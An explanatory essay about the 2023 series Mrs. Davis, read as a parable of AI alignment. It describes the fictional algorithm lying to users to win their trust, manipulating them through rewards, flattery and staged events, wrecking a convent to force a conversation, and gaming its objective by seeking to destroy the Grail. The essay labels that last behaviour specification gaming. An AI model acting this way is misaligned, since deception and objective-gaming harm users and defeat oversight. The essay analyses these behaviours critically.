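# Mrs. Davis (2023): the television series about an all-powerful algorithm, read as a parable of AI alignment

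## What is Mrs. Davis, and what happens in it?

*Mrs. Davis* is an eight-episode American science-fiction comedy drama that the streaming service Peacock released in 2023. It follows Sister Simone, a nun in Nevada who sets out to destroy an artificial intelligence that most of the world consults and obeys. Americans know the AI as Mrs. Davis, and characters also call it the Algorithm. The AI agrees to delete itself if Simone first finds and destroys the Holy Grail.

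Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof created the series, and Betty Gilpin stars as Simone. Hernandez, who came from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *Young Sheldon*, was the showrunner, her first time doing the job alone, according to The Austin Chronicle's *SXSW TV Review* (2023). Lindelof was better known, for *Lost*, *The Leftovers* and *Watchmen*. According to Looper's *The Ending Of Mrs. Davis Explained*, the two began working together after Lindelof picked Hernandez's script, about nuns who look after children with expiration dates, from a pile of blind submissions. The AI became part of the story during the pandemic, when Hernandez joked that she wished for an app to tell people what to do. The staff included churchgoers and computer programmers. The writers got the episode titles by feeding plot descriptions to an AI program and keeping what it produced, so the third episode is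 called "A Baby with Wings, a Sad Boy with Wings and a Great Helmet".

The series opened at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin, Texas, on 11 March 2023. Peacock released the first four episodes on 20 April and the rest weekly until 18 May. There was no second season. Before the premiere, Hernandez had told Den of Geek that she thought of the story as a closed loop (*Mrs. Davis Ending Explained*), and in May the producers moved the series from the Emmy drama category to the limited series category.

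Critics liked *Mrs. Davis*. On Rotten Tomatoes, 92% of its 60 reviews (59 in some accounts) are favourable. Metacritic, which averages review scores, gives it 78 out of 100 based on 23 reviews.

### The world of the story

The series is set in a version of 2023 where one AI, Mrs. Davis, talks to people through earbuds, answers their questions and gives them things to do. In other countries it goes by Mum, Madonna or Mamá. Judy Berman's review for *Time*, *Damon Lindelof’s Mrs. Davis Is a Wild Allegory of Faith* (Berman, 2023), compares it to an all-powerful Siri with the manner of a kindergarten teacher. The algorithm has no body, so it acts through its users. They go on quests for it, earn visible "wings" and serve as proxies, repeating aloud what it tells them through an earpiece.

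The algorithm's admiring users credit it with ending famine and war and with finding a job for everyone who wants one. *Get your wings with quirky hit sci-fi series Mrs Davis* (Terblanche, 2023) quotes a line of their praise, "She has healed and united us." In the first episode, a woman on a rescue ship tells Arthur Schrodinger, a scientist who has spent ten years on a desert island, that the world was broken when he vanished and that the algorithm has fixed it. At this point, he and the audience have only her word for that. Still, Simone's own Mother Superior thinks the AI does more good than harm, and the story depends on the claim being at least roughly true, because a nun fighting a machine that starved people would be a much simpler heroine.

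Sources disagree on how many people use the algorithm. SlashFilm's *Get Wings Or Die Trying* describes almost everyone as following it, and Berman calls people who abstain "incredibly rare". TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* (2023) says it rules more than half the population, and Owen Harris, who directed four of the episodes, speaks there of half the world. Half the world in 2023 was about four billion people, which fits the "billions of users" on Peacock's *Mrs. Davis* page. But that would leave another four billion who don't use it, so abstaining would not be rare. It is safest to say that billions of people use the algorithm and that refusing it makes a person unusual where Simone lives.

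### The main characters

- **Simone** (Betty Gilpin) was Elizabeth "Lizzie" Abbott before she took her vows. Her parents were stage magicians and she grew up as the plant in their audience. At the convent she makes jam, and she also rides out on horseback to expose con artists who rob people with magic tricks.
- **Preston Wiley** (Jake McDorman) is her ex-boyfriend, a would-be rodeo cowboy who has spent his family fortune on an underground resistance to the algorithm.
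- **Jay** (Andy McQueen) cooks in a falafel restaurant that Simone reaches through prayer. He is Jesus, and her husband.
- **Celeste and Monty Abbott** (Elizabeth Marvel and David Arquette) are Simone's parents. Monty apparently died about three years ago, in a trick with a tank of acid.
- **Mother Superior** (Margo Martindale) heads the convent and gives Simone the closeness that Celeste does not.
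- **Clara** (Mathilde Ollivier) is the last person known to have held the Grail. Schrodinger (Ben Chaplin) is her father, and her mother, Mathilde (Katja Herbers), leads the secret order that guards it.
- **Joy** (Ashley Romans) is the programmer who wrote the algorithm's original code.

### The plot

The series opens in Paris in 1307. The Knights Templar, a military order, burn at the stake, and soldiers raid a convent whose nuns turn out to be Templars guarding the Grail. One nun escapes with the Grail.

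In 2023 Simone refuses to speak to the algorithm, which she blames for her father's death and calls "it" where others say "she". To get her attention, it wrecks her life, luring the nuns to a fake shaved-ice stand, blowing up their jam, and then engineering the sale of the convent. Simone gives in and meets it through a proxy, a kindergarten teacher. According to TV Obsessive's *Mrs. Davis S1E1 Recap and Analysis* (2023), the algorithm cheerfully admits all this and offers her a wish, within the laws of nature, if she finds and destroys the Grail. She wishes for it to shut itself down, and they shake hands on it.

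Wiley's resistance wants the same thing and also uses trickery. The Germans who kidnap Simone in the first episode are his men posing as Grail hunters. Wiley secretly took his wings from the algorithm without earning them, and in exchange he agreed to die on a set date. Simone first met Jay seven years earlier, when she prayed for Wiley before a dangerous bull ride and found herself in the restaurant. She fell in love with him, left Wiley and became a nun.

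The search leads through Britain to a cell in the Vatican, where the real Pope, who has been replaced by an impostor, has a videotape. It shows that the scenes of 1307 came from a commercial for British Knights sneakers, but the Grail in it was real. The order that guards the Grail, the Sisters of the Coin, has to show it to one per cent of humanity every year, and because the population was growing so fast, Mathilde had chosen a Super Bowl commercial. The commercial never aired. Clara, who starred in it, swapped the Grail for a copy, tried to destroy the original by drinking from it, and died when her head exploded. Her liver went to two injured children, Simone and Wiley. Schrodinger then fed the Grail to a sperm whale. He suspects the transplant has made the pair immune.

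To get inside the whale, Simone needs the acid-proof diving suit from Monty's last trick. Celeste, who has the suit, is convinced that Monty is alive and that Simone helped him hide. Simone pretends this is true, gets the suit, and lets the whale swallow her. In its stomach she is back in the restaurant, where she meets Jay's "Boss", his mother Mary. Mary made the Grail out of Jay's skull, and it has held him between life and death ever since. If Simone destroys it, he will be free, but she will never see him again.

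Simone washes ashore with the Grail. Malfunctioning proxies have been blurting out an address, and she follows it to Joy. Joy explains that the algorithm began as an app that the restaurant chain Buffalo Wild Wings turned down, and that the whole quest comes from a misread line of company prose, to which Simone responds, "This is so dumb."

She finishes the quest anyway. With Mother Superior beside her in the old convent, she says goodbye to Jay and drinks, and the Grail crumbles. Wiley reports for his death and boards a roller coaster that his handler assures him will kill him, but he survives. The deadline was a ruse to make people see the worth of their lives. Simone also learns that Monty faked his death with the algorithm's help, hid in a piano at his own funeral so he could burst out, and died inside. Celeste opens the piano and finds him.

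Celeste then acts as the algorithm's proxy in its last conversation with her daughter, Simone. Simone asks it to shut down, and it does, as it had agreed to. People around the world who relied on it flounder. A car crashes, and a shopping cart stands abandoned in a parking lot. Simone and Wiley ride off into the sunset.

The final shot shows a windmill that the algorithm had powered by sending users in shifts to pedal an exercise bike. The last of them has already stumbled out of the building, but Connolly's *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings* describes the windmill still turning, "just barely", until the screen cuts to black. Looper puts this down to the wind. Harris, who directed the episode, told Connolly that it could be the breeze, which might be spiritual, or something more mechanical, and that he did not know which. He told TVLine that the only thing he knew for certain about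 the algorithm was "We've turned her off", and that he was not sure what even that meant.

### Four terms, and what it means to read a parable

Few critics used the word "alignment" about the series. The term comes from AI research, where it means the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is separate from the problem of making the system capable. A route planner that always finds the shortest road is very capable, but it is slightly misaligned if the driver wanted the safest one.

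An objective is what a system is built or trained to maximise. In machine learning it is usually a number, and training repeatedly adjusts the system to increase it. Anything the designers cared about but left out of that number does not directly affect the result.

Peacock's publicity says that Mrs. Davis desires only to make humans happy. No programmer could use that as an objective until somebody decided how to measure happiness. A stand-in measure is a quantity that a system has to raise because its makers' real goal is hard to measure. For instance, a restaurant that wants contented customers may count five-star ratings. Technical papers call this kind of measure a "proxy", but in *Mrs. Davis* a proxy is a person with an earpiece.

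A recommendation system is software that chooses what each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. A video site, for example, may estimate how likely a viewer is to watch each of thousands of clips and put the most likely ones at the top. Terblanche connects the series with this kind of software. Her article opens with feeds that lead a reader from advice about sleep to a "clean living" group and then to stranger groups. Unlike a feed, the fictional algorithm also sends people out to do things.

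A parable is an invented story that makes a point about something outside itself. Readers match parts of the story to parts of the world, then check whether the relationships between those parts match too. Berman, who calls the series an allegory, matches the AI to a god, and she found the resulting verdict on technology as a deity "thuddingly obvious". In a reading about alignment, Joy would stand for the people who build AI systems, the text she loaded into her app for an objective, and the hunt for the Grail for what can happen when a system follows its instructions in a sense nobody meant. Hernandez and Lindelof wrote the misunderstanding into the plot, but the alignment reading adds the technical vocabulary.

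Much of the plot, including Jay's restaurant and the liver that protects its owner from holy relics, corresponds to nothing in machine learning, and it would be a mistake to look for parallels. Other details are there because they made the writers laugh. Hernandez told Syfy Wire in *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis* that the restaurant chain was for a long time only a placeholder that they expected to have to change, so it can't matter much that it is a restaurant chain and not, say, an insurance company.

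Even a good match between the series and AI alignment can prove only so much. The algorithm keeps its promise to shut down because two writers decided that it would, and they could as easily have written the opposite. We would have to test real systems to learn whether they would do the same.

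## How does the algorithm get people to obey it?

Most people in *Mrs. Davis* obey the algorithm because they enjoy it. Inverse describes users who happily carry out its tasks, and according to TV Guide they love the app so much that it has made all other social media obsolete. Simone dislikes the algorithm, and it ruins her life until she agrees to talk to it. Its other methods seem gentler.

### The earpiece and the proxy

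Users listen to the algorithm through a single earbud. The audience never hears it, and neither do the people standing next to a user, who have to take the user's word for what it said. Damon Lindelof, who created the series with Tara Hernandez, wanted it this way and told NPR that he did not want to know what the algorithm sounds like (*Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'*, WVXU). He compared the arrangement to Moses coming down and reporting what God had told him.

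The algorithm uses proxies to speak to people who refuse the earpiece, and it chooses some of these proxies carefully. In the second episode, Simone stops for a doughnut, and Tina and Larry walk into the shop. As Looper's *The 12 Wildest Moments In Peacock's Mrs. Davis* explains, the couple used to pose as her parents in the audience of the magic act and return her to her real parents at this shop. Tina then speaks for the algorithm, so Simone hears its case from someone she has known since childhood.

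A proxy can also refuse to pass on what the algorithm says. In the sixth episode, Simone recruits a woman in a restaurant as a proxy and asks whether Simone's father is alive. According to The Cinemaholic, the woman finds the answer too disturbing to repeat. Simone has always used proxies until now, but to get the answer she has to listen to the algorithm herself, and she does. Whether or not the algorithm planned this, the woman's refusal leads to the direct conversation it has sought since the first episode.

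### A name and a voice for each user

The creators named the app after one of Hernandez's first schoolteachers, which suits its manner in America. Elsewhere its names are more maternal, which makes its instructions sound as if they come from somebody who cares about the user. On a train to Scotland, a proxy with a cheerful British accent interrupts Simone's prayers on behalf of "Mum", according to TV Obsessive. Other names for the algorithm include Mamá, which means the same thing, and Madonna, a name for the mother of Jesus.

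Hernandez believes the algorithm tailors more than its name to each user. She told WVXU that it takes an individual approach, much as people can give Siri a British accent, and presents itself as "the voice that you personally need to hear". This is her own idea, and the series never lets us hear that voice, but one scene does show the algorithm openly adjusting its style to win Simone over. During the conversation with Tina, it tries some absurd humour on Simone. When the joke fails, it remarks aloud on the kind of communication she would prefer in future. Simone answers that it sounds exactly like her mother, at which point it malfunctions and has Tina recite part of an address. Looper's *The Mrs. Davis Episode 2 Moment That May Show The Algorithm's Weakness* treats this glitch as a possible weakness.

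### Wings

Wings are the algorithm's main reward. They appear only on the screen of a smartphone pointed at the user, like a camera filter. Simone compares them to a blue check on Twitter or a black American Express card. Their only use is to show other people that the user has the algorithm's approval.

Most of what we learn about wings comes from JQ (Chris Diamantopoulos), Wiley's right-hand man in the resistance, who shouts through a multiscreen presentation in the second episode. When Simone supposes that the app gives you wings if you use it for long enough, he replies that it uses you for long enough and gives you strings. SlashFilm quotes his account of how the algorithm convinces every user that they need wings "to be happy, to be respected, to be seen", then makes wings almost impossible to get. JQ knows of people who have completed a thousand quests and still have none.

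JQ's figure of a thousand quests may be unreliable, because the same presentation ends with one of his men faking a fatal fall from the roof. But his explanation makes sense. A status symbol loses its value once everyone has it, so for wings to motivate billions of people, the algorithm would have to disappoint most of them. Using wings this way would take no resources, because they are only a picture.

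Users usually earn wings through quests and acts of kindness, but the algorithm needed them to build the fake shaved-ice stand and blow up the convent's jam, which is hard to call kind. SlashFilm cites the stand as an example of how quickly the algorithm can mobilise users. Those who took part presumably wanted wings, as most users do. The algorithm wanted Simone's attention, and got it through the explosion and the sale of the convent.

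The nuns lost their income and their home, and had to leave for new postings around the world. According to TV Obsessive, the postings sounded rather nice, and each departing sister got a gift card, so the algorithm seems to have tried to compensate them, though without asking them first. We don't know how much its helpers understood. A user might have agreed to put up a shaved-ice stand in the desert, seen no harm in it, and never learned what it was for. If an organiser splits a job into enough pieces, it may not need anyone who is willing to do the whole job.

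### Expiration

Users unwilling to complete a thousand quests can take a shortcut and get their wings immediately, along with a tattooed barcode giving the date they must report to one of the algorithm's pyramids to die. JQ says the pyramids may incinerate people, although some applicants get "a nice chunk of time" first. The wings and barcodes both turn out to be left over from the app's origins.

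In an article published the week of the premiere, SlashFilm treated these deaths as real and asked what the algorithm could gain from them. Viewers had good reason to believe in the deaths at that point. In the first episode, a frightened woman with marks on her arm takes Mother Superior away in a helicopter, and a nun wonders aloud whether she has been taken to the place where they make you dead.

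The series follows only Wiley's case to the end. On his 25th birthday he learned that the rodeos he had won as a boy were rigged. He went to the arena to prove himself by riding a bull, but backed out, and he lost Simone the same day. He assumed she had left because he was a coward. According to TV Obsessive, he took the wings so that people would look at him and see that he mattered. Jake McDorman, who plays him, calls this shortcut the coward's way in SlashFilm's *Mrs. Davis Star Jake McDorman On That Finale Roller Coaster*.

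In the finale, Wiley reports to the pyramid and tells his handler, Transition Assistant Dani (Sherri Saum), that the whole thing is a bluff. She keeps insisting that he will die that day, then shows him a roller coaster that will supposedly give him a painless, euphoric death by starving his brain of oxygen. The design is real, though nobody has built it. According to Den of Geek, Julijonas Urbonas drew it up in 2010 as a doctoral candidate at the Royal College of Art in London, with a first hill of 1,600 feet and seven loops of decreasing size. Wiley gets in and survives the ride. Dani explains that people come to the pyramid because they feel worthless, and when she asks how he feels now, he says in tears, "I am worthy."

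This only works if Wiley believes her. In *Mrs. Davis' Jake McDorman on Finding Real Drama in a 'Hyper-Real' Finale*, McDorman tells Connolly that he worried about this during filming. He discussed it with Hernandez and the director, Owen Harris, because Wiley would have seemed much less heroic if he were sure of surviving. McDorman played the early jokes as bravado that Dani gradually wears down. Harris kept most of the ride out of sight for a similar reason. He says in Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Director Discusses the Finale's Roller Coaster Ending* that he wanted to create the fear through what we glimpse.

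It is unclear whether expiration was a trick for everybody or only for Wiley. Popsugar's *Mrs. Davis's Absolutely Bonkers Ending, Explained* reads it as a general way to make followers value their lives, and Dani's explanation supports that. But the finale shows only one survivor, and the only account of the others comes from an employee who has spent the day lying to him. McDorman noted that the resistance's story about incineration was clearly not quite right and that the season never settles the matter. I think the deaths are probably all fake, since the algorithm has no apparent reason to save its worst enemy and kill its admirers.

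Wiley benefits a good deal. He throws away his cowboy boots and leaves at peace with himself, and Harris told TVLine that the real obstacle had been psychological. The algorithm benefits too, because Wiley blew up the resistance's headquarters and sent his men home before turning himself in. But he had to live under a death sentence, and other users may have been harmed more. Someone who expects to die at forty might decide not to save money or have children, and couldn't get those years back after the roller coaster.

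### Quests, and why everyone is the chosen one

A quest turns a task into a story with the user as its hero. When the algorithm first asks Simone to find the Grail, it tells her she is "quite literally the only person on the planet" who can do it, and in the next episode it says almost the same thing through Tina. JQ tells her the algorithm has "Chosen-Oned" her, and that it has done the same to a lapsed priest, an antiquities professor and a scholar of world religions. He thinks the Grail is imaginary and the quest tests people who might look after the algorithm's servers.

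The creators did intend the joke about chosen ones, though he is wrong about the Grail. Lindelof told WVXU that he was as guilty as anyone of writing heroes with a destiny, and he named Neo, Harry Potter and Katniss Everdeen as examples. He and Hernandez thought it would be funny if the algorithm told everyone that they were the chosen one. This could even be true of every user, if the algorithm writes each of them a separate quest that no one else is right for.

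Lindelof also explained why the quests are so corny. If an algorithm's job is to give users what they want, he said, it will tend towards what they already know, and in storytelling that means tropes. The Grail is the most overused of these. *Time* quotes a character in the series making the same point: "Algorithms love cliché".

The reasoning holds up outside the joke. Suppose that a program has to choose a story for a stranger and can go only by what has pleased people before. The Grail has centuries of evidence behind it. A new story might please the stranger more, but it has no record, so the program would be taking a risk by choosing it. Repeat the choice for billions of users and they all get knights and destinies. (The finale adds a sillier reason for this particular cliché, which lies in the code.)

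The algorithm's flattery can be true, as it is in Simone's case, because she really can destroy the Grail. In its account of the ending, Looper credits the algorithm with picking the right person, since it can process far more information than a human can.

Some of the algorithm's projects are much smaller. In the second episode, Simone meets a widower who is searching for his late wife's piano. The algorithm finds all the 1948 Wurlitzers and has them brought to one field, where he finds hers. Tina, speaking as the algorithm's proxy, remarks that sometimes the best way to find the right piano is to find all of them. The algorithm gives the widower what he wanted, but it also makes sure that Simone is there to see it, soon after the resistance's presentation. She admits that she had forgotten to pray for him. TV Obsessive counts this as a point for the algorithm.

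In its last conversation with Simone, the algorithm, speaking through Celeste, points out a windmill as an example of the good it does. A new volunteer comes every two hours to pedal, according to Nupur Bosmiya's recap for Leisurebyte. The volunteers apparently want something useful to do, and the algorithm gives them that and some exercise.

It is less clear who gains anything else from the pedalling. Looper calls the windmill broken, and nobody mentions flour or electricity. The windmill stands behind a diner that Simone often visited as a child, and according to The Cinemaholic's *Mrs Davis Season 1 Finale Recap*, the algorithm said it had fixed the place. The pedalling may be partly a present for Simone, or it may be mainly a way to keep the pedallers busy.

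In the final shot, the windmill is still turning. One viewer on MetaFilter read this more hopefully, as a sign that somebody has come to enjoy the work and carries on "whether Mrs. Davis gives you points or not". But Connolly describes the last user stumbling out before that shot, so the user seems to stop pedalling when the algorithm stops asking.

### The lie to Celeste

Celeste had photographs from a cash machine that showed Monty alive days after his supposed death in the acid. She asked the algorithm whether Simone had helped him fake it. The algorithm knew that Simone had not, but Celeste would not accept that, so it told her what she wanted to hear. It confesses this to Simone in the sixth episode. According to The Cinemaholic, it also admits that it gets people to trust it by lying to them in this way.

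Celeste wanted someone to confirm her suspicion, and the algorithm did. The Cinemaholic, writing before the finale, guessed that the truth would have turned her against the algorithm, because she would have suspected that Monty had let it in on his plan. The finale shows that he had, so if Celeste wanted to know who his accomplice was, an honest answer would have named the algorithm. The lie pleased her and also kept the blame away from the algorithm.

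The lie lost Simone the trust of her mother, Celeste, who treated her as an accomplice until apologising in the finale. It also hurt Celeste, who kept hunting for a man who was dead inside a piano. The lie even helped the quest, because when Simone needed the diving suit, she only had to confess to something her mother already believed.

### Reward, flattery, deception and staging

The algorithm influences people in four ways, which differ in what would happen if the user found out.

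Reward can work even when users know it is being used to motivate them. They know they are working for wings, and those who despair of earning them take an expiration date to get them instead. Flattery is easier to undermine, because "You are the only one" means less once you hear that a professor and a priest have been told something similar. Simone carries on after hearing this from JQ, but she has her own reason to, since she wants her wish.

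Deception works only while the user is unaware of it, so Celeste would have had no reason to believe the algorithm's lie if she had found out about it. Lying also makes the algorithm's honest answers harder to trust. After Simone learns that it lies to please people, it tells her where her father is. The answer is true, but she can't be sure until Celeste opens the piano.

Staging means arranging events so that people draw their own conclusions, and it doesn't have to involve a false statement. The pianos in the field are real, but Wiley's roller coaster has no effect without Dani's lies. The shaved-ice stand had to fool the nuns for only a few minutes. The pressure on Simone worked even though she knew who was behind it, so TV Obsessive objects to calling it a "force", the magician's term for steering people into a choice they believe is their own.

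The resistance stages events too. Its fake Germans were convincing enough that SlashFilm listed the kidnapping among the algorithm's own schemes. Simone's horse seems to die in the first episode, when Wiley's men strap a bomb to it that was meant to be fake. But the algorithm had swapped in another horse, which presumably died instead. It keeps this from Simone until the last day, when it tells Wiley where to find her horse so that he can bring it back to her.

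## Where did the algorithm come from, and why does it want the Grail destroyed?

The finale opens in 2013, ten years before the rest of the story, as Joy, a young programmer, pitches an app to a room of executives. In Connolly's account, she asks them to imagine technology that helps its users without harming them. Her app would reward people for helping one another, which she calls "incentivizing acts of service", and according to Popsugar she promises that it would make the world more compassionate. Viewers don't learn at first which company the executives work for, and for much of the scene they can see only the letters "NG" on its sign. Harris, the director, told Screen Rant that he liked giving viewers a hint of the answer before revealing it.

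### How a malfunction leads Simone to Joy

Simone finds Joy through a glitch in the algorithm. In the second episode, when Simone mentions her mother, the algorithm makes Tina recite, "Your mother? Redirect, 1042, Sandy Springs." Looper notes that Tina can't explain the line and says she is only repeating what she hears. The same thing happens with other proxies. TV Obsessive noticed that the algorithm could say "Celeste" and malfunctioned only at "mother", and wondered whether Celeste might not be Simone's biological mother. That was a reasonable guess, but the glitch referred to the algorithm's own mother, Joy.

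Simone has a house number and a place name but no street. The street name comes from the crowd that sings "Electric Avenue" at her when she washes up on the beach with the Grail. High On Films explains that Sandy Springs was the neighbourhood's name in the seventies, so the full address is 1042 Electric Avenue. According to The Cinemaholic's *Who Made Mrs Davis?*, Simone connects the glitch with the word that triggers it and concludes that the address must belong to whoever made the algorithm.

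Simone visits Joy, who is at home celebrating her grandmother's birthday, and tells her that she is the algorithm's mother and that its subconscious has been dropping hints. Joy replies that it has no subconscious, only a subroutine, according to Leisurebyte's *Mrs Davis Episode 8 Recap and Review*. A subroutine is a piece of code that a program runs whenever something calls for it, so on Joy's view the word "mother" triggers old code that outputs the address. She also objects to calling the algorithm "she". Collins summarises her position in *“Mrs. Davis” thoughts, Season One, Episode Eight* as being that algorithms have coders rather than mothers.

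Simone isn't persuaded. In their last conversation she tells the algorithm that, somewhere in its subconscious, it always wanted her to know where it came from. Popsugar agrees and suggests that it wanted, in some strange way, to go home. Joy's explanation fits the proxies, who recite the same few words each time without knowing why. It fits the singing less well, because a whole crowd had to be on the right beach with the right song when Simone came out of the sea, and that looks more like a plan than a fault.

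### The rejected app

Joy then tells Simone that the executives worked for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chain of sports bars that sells chicken wings. Joy had gone to them because she thought a major brand would be the easiest way to spread her app around the world. The critic's essay *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All* describes the design as a back door, since customers would download an app that sold wings and it would get them to look after each other.

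The chain turned her down. *Should We Be Scared of Buffalo Wild Wings?* (2023), from the entertainment site Vulture, says it needed an app that could sell chicken, and hers did much more. Digital Trends' *Mrs. Davis season 1 ending, explained* calls the pitch far too ambitious for the company's marketing plans. Sources differ on whether the chain had asked for it. Looper says it hired Joy to design an app and she overdid it, while most of the others say she only made a pitch. Either way, the chain never used the program, so Mrs. Davis was never a working restaurant loyalty scheme.

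Joy removed the references to the brand and put the rest of the code online as open source, so anyone could read, copy and change it. The series barely explains how it then spread to billions of earpieces. Den of Geek suggests that other programmers tweaked it, while High On Films suggests that it learned by itself. No company seems to be in charge of it by 2023. Joy gives Simone permission to destroy it, though it isn't clear that she still has any more say than anyone else who has the code.

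### What Joy left in the code

Joy removed the chain's name from the app but left in features that had made sense for a restaurant. The wings were originally chicken wings, which the restaurant would have served to users who earned them by doing a good deed. The program still awards wings, but with no restaurant to serve them, users get only the picture.

The expiration dates and tattooed barcodes come from coupons. A coupon gives the customer something free and expires on a printed date. The algorithm's bargain also has a free reward and a set date, but on that date the user dies. According to Popsugar, Simone makes the connection to coupons herself after hearing about the manual.

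Connolly adds that the birthday gifts the algorithm gives everyone come from a restaurant promotion. Another apparent leftover appears in the final conversation, when the algorithm asks Simone to rate her experience from one to five before it shuts down, and she gives it five stars. Den of Geek leaves open whether the algorithm's whole desire to make people happy is customer-service programming that nobody removed or whether it has developed real empathy.

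Removing the name would have been the easy part of Joy's job, because a programmer can search for a name. The most important text that remained was a sentence that didn't contain the name, so that search would have missed it.

### The rule about the Holy Grail

Joy had loaded the chain's employee manual into the core of the program. According to Johnston's *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show*, the manual begins, "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail." Vulture calls this the manual's "No. 1 Golden Rule". Most writers say the line comes from the manual, but some describe it as company copy, and Looper describes it as part of a mission statement that Joy wrote herself.

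This version also best explains the mistake. A new waiter reading the staff manual would know what the sentence meant, because people call something a holy grail when they would love to have it but don't really expect to get it. The rule means that staff should try as hard as they can, and it more or less implies that they will sometimes fail. The literal words don't include any of that, since they mention only a percentage and a cup.

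Joy thinks the algorithm calculated that 100% satisfaction was impossible, and that it is now "gaming for that by taking your holy bowl out of the equation". The first part of her theory is easy to accept, because a single unhappy customer is enough to miss a target of 100%, and the algorithm has billions of customers who want incompatible things. Simone's father, Monty, needed his tricks to stay secret, but his audience wanted to know how he did them and could ask the algorithm. It couldn't please both, and Monty came to believe it was killing magic.

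The rule treats complete satisfaction and the Holy Grail as the same thing. If the algorithm cannot achieve complete satisfaction, it can still remove the target by destroying the Grail. That wouldn't make anybody more satisfied. It would only improve the algorithm's record against the rule, and only if the algorithm doesn't count a destroyed target as a missed one.

All this is Joy's guess. Johnston writes that she "assumes" it, and Popsugar that she "guesses". Joy wrote the original code, so she is better placed to guess than anyone else in the story, but that was ten years ago and other people have probably changed the program since. Looper and some other explainers repeat her theory as fact.

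TVLine, by contrast, says the algorithm misinterpreted the chain's marketing copy and so sent Simone across continents, much as Google Maps sometimes sends drivers down streets that don't exist. Syfy Wire likewise says the algorithm terribly misinterpreted its original code. On this reading, the algorithm is trying to do what it was told but has mistaken a figure of speech for an instruction.

Joy's theory also depends on that misreading, because without it a bowl inside a whale would have nothing to do with customer service. But she thinks the algorithm then recognised that it was failing and found a way to stop failing without satisfying everyone. AI researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective while defeating its purpose. Joy uses an everyday word instead.

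Joy's theory explains more of the plot than a simple misreading does. A program that took the rule literally ought to ask for the Grail to be found and kept safe, since the rule presents it as the best thing a restaurant could have, but the algorithm asks from the beginning for somebody to destroy it. But Joy has to suppose that the machine's abilities are very uneven. It can prove that universal satisfaction is impossible and pick out one of the two people alive who might survive drinking from the Grail, yet it doesn't recognise a common expression. Joy sees no difficulty in this, and agrees that "algorithms are super dumb" when Simone calls the whole thing dumb.

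Neither account explains why the algorithm agrees to shut itself down if Simone succeeds, since it can't satisfy anyone after that. Perhaps shutting down would still meet its goal, because with no customers it would have no unhappy ones.

One viewer on MetaFilter, persuaded by Joy's pitch, thought the algorithm's problems could mostly be solved by having people sanity-check its decisions. That would surely have worked here, because anyone at Buffalo Wild Wings who saw a plan to destroy the Holy Grail, with the manual's first page given as the reason, would have spotted the error. But the chain had turned the app down, so none of its staff were overseeing the algorithm. Simone saw the plan and carried it out, but she didn't learn the reason until she had the Grail.

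### How the makers arrived at chicken wings

The writers came up with the rule before they chose a restaurant. Lindelof told Connolly that once they had a Grail quest, they thought of a line in the code calling customer satisfaction "our holy grail". They then needed a company that might say it. He and Hernandez are both sports fans and kept seeing Buffalo Wild Wings advertisements during games. The line therefore probably doesn't come from the chain's real handbook, which the writers read only after the company agreed to take part.

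The writers wanted the answer to be silly. Lindelof compared it to Dumb Starbucks, a stunt from the comedy series *Nathan for You* for which Nathan Fielder opened a copy of a Starbucks with "Dumb" added to every name. Lindelof liked the idea of being very pretentious and then revealing something stupid. The sneaker commercial behind the show's 1307 scenes came from the same impulse. The writers had first wanted a different brand but couldn't get permission.

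Lindelof also gave a more serious reason. He said people imagine technology as something like Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, when in fact corporations make these algorithms "in order to sell us something". Hernandez told Syfy Wire that they thought it would be funny for the wizard behind the curtain to be a corporate entity. They tried out other companies but liked the sound of this one.

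Harris heard about the restaurant chain in his first conversation with the two creators, after they sent him the script of the first episode. He told Den of Geek that the chain was fundamental to the tone of the series, because stories about AI usually end by revealing somebody a bit sinister behind the machine, which he tends to find anticlimactic.

The joke depended on the company's consent. Lindelof said that he and Hernandez were more nervous about meeting its executives than about pitching the series. The chain's chief marketing officer told Vulture that Lindelof had called the public relations team to say the show only worked with the chain on board, and that Warner Bros., whose television studio made the series, had sent over all the scripts before filming. Hernandez says that it wasn't product placement, though Vulture's writer suspected that Joy's line about "26 sauces and seasonings"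 had started as a note from the company.

It's easy to see why the chain was willing. The story portrays it as a harmless business that wants to sell chicken and rejects a machine that goes on to run the world.

Once the company had agreed, the writers went through its employee handbook for details to plant in earlier episodes. Connolly lists the wings, the coupon-style expiration dates and the birthday gifts among them. Hernandez may have had the idea of expiration dates before there was any app, because the script that first brought her to Lindelof's attention was about children who had them. The coupons could have been a way to explain that idea. The writers also kept trying to include blue cheese, the usual dip for wings, but decided that it would reveal the secret.

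### The app that the chain really has

After the finale, Vulture's writer tried the real Buffalo Wild Wings app to see how much it resembled Joy's. The writer allowed all the tracking the app requested, including location, and turned on notifications in the hope of receiving a quest. None came, not even an instruction to go to the nearest branch and order something. The app also had no conversational AI.

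The closest thing to Mrs. Davis in the real app was a tab marked "Play", where users could earn points towards wings by answering trivia questions or by betting on sports through a partnership with the gambling company BetMGM. Vulture's writer thought the trivia questions were dumb, and found it "bitterly funny" that the real app rewarded betting where Joy's would have rewarded service to others. Betting does suit the executives in the story, though, since people who bet on a game have a reason to watch it in a sports bar.

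The chain made little use of its part in the series. Its app didn't mention *Mrs. Davis*, though its desktop website had a poster for the show with an offer of six boneless wings for a dollar with any burger. Peacock was giving away ten $25 gift cards and a bottle of sauce on Twitter.

In the series, JQ complains about people who have finished a thousand quests and still have no wings. The real app gives free wings for a month to anyone who earns 1,000 trivia points. When Vulture's writer looked at the leaderboard, only one person, Daryl S., had reached that total.

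## Why is its opponent a nun?

Hernandez had a script about nuns before she made the joke about an app that led to the algorithm in *Mrs. Davis*. Collider quotes the creators as saying that within half an hour of the joke they had decided the nuns should fight such an app, because it "would ultimately replace God." According to Lussier in *How Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez Found the Line With Mrs. Davis*, the series grew out of the question of what a nun would think of that.

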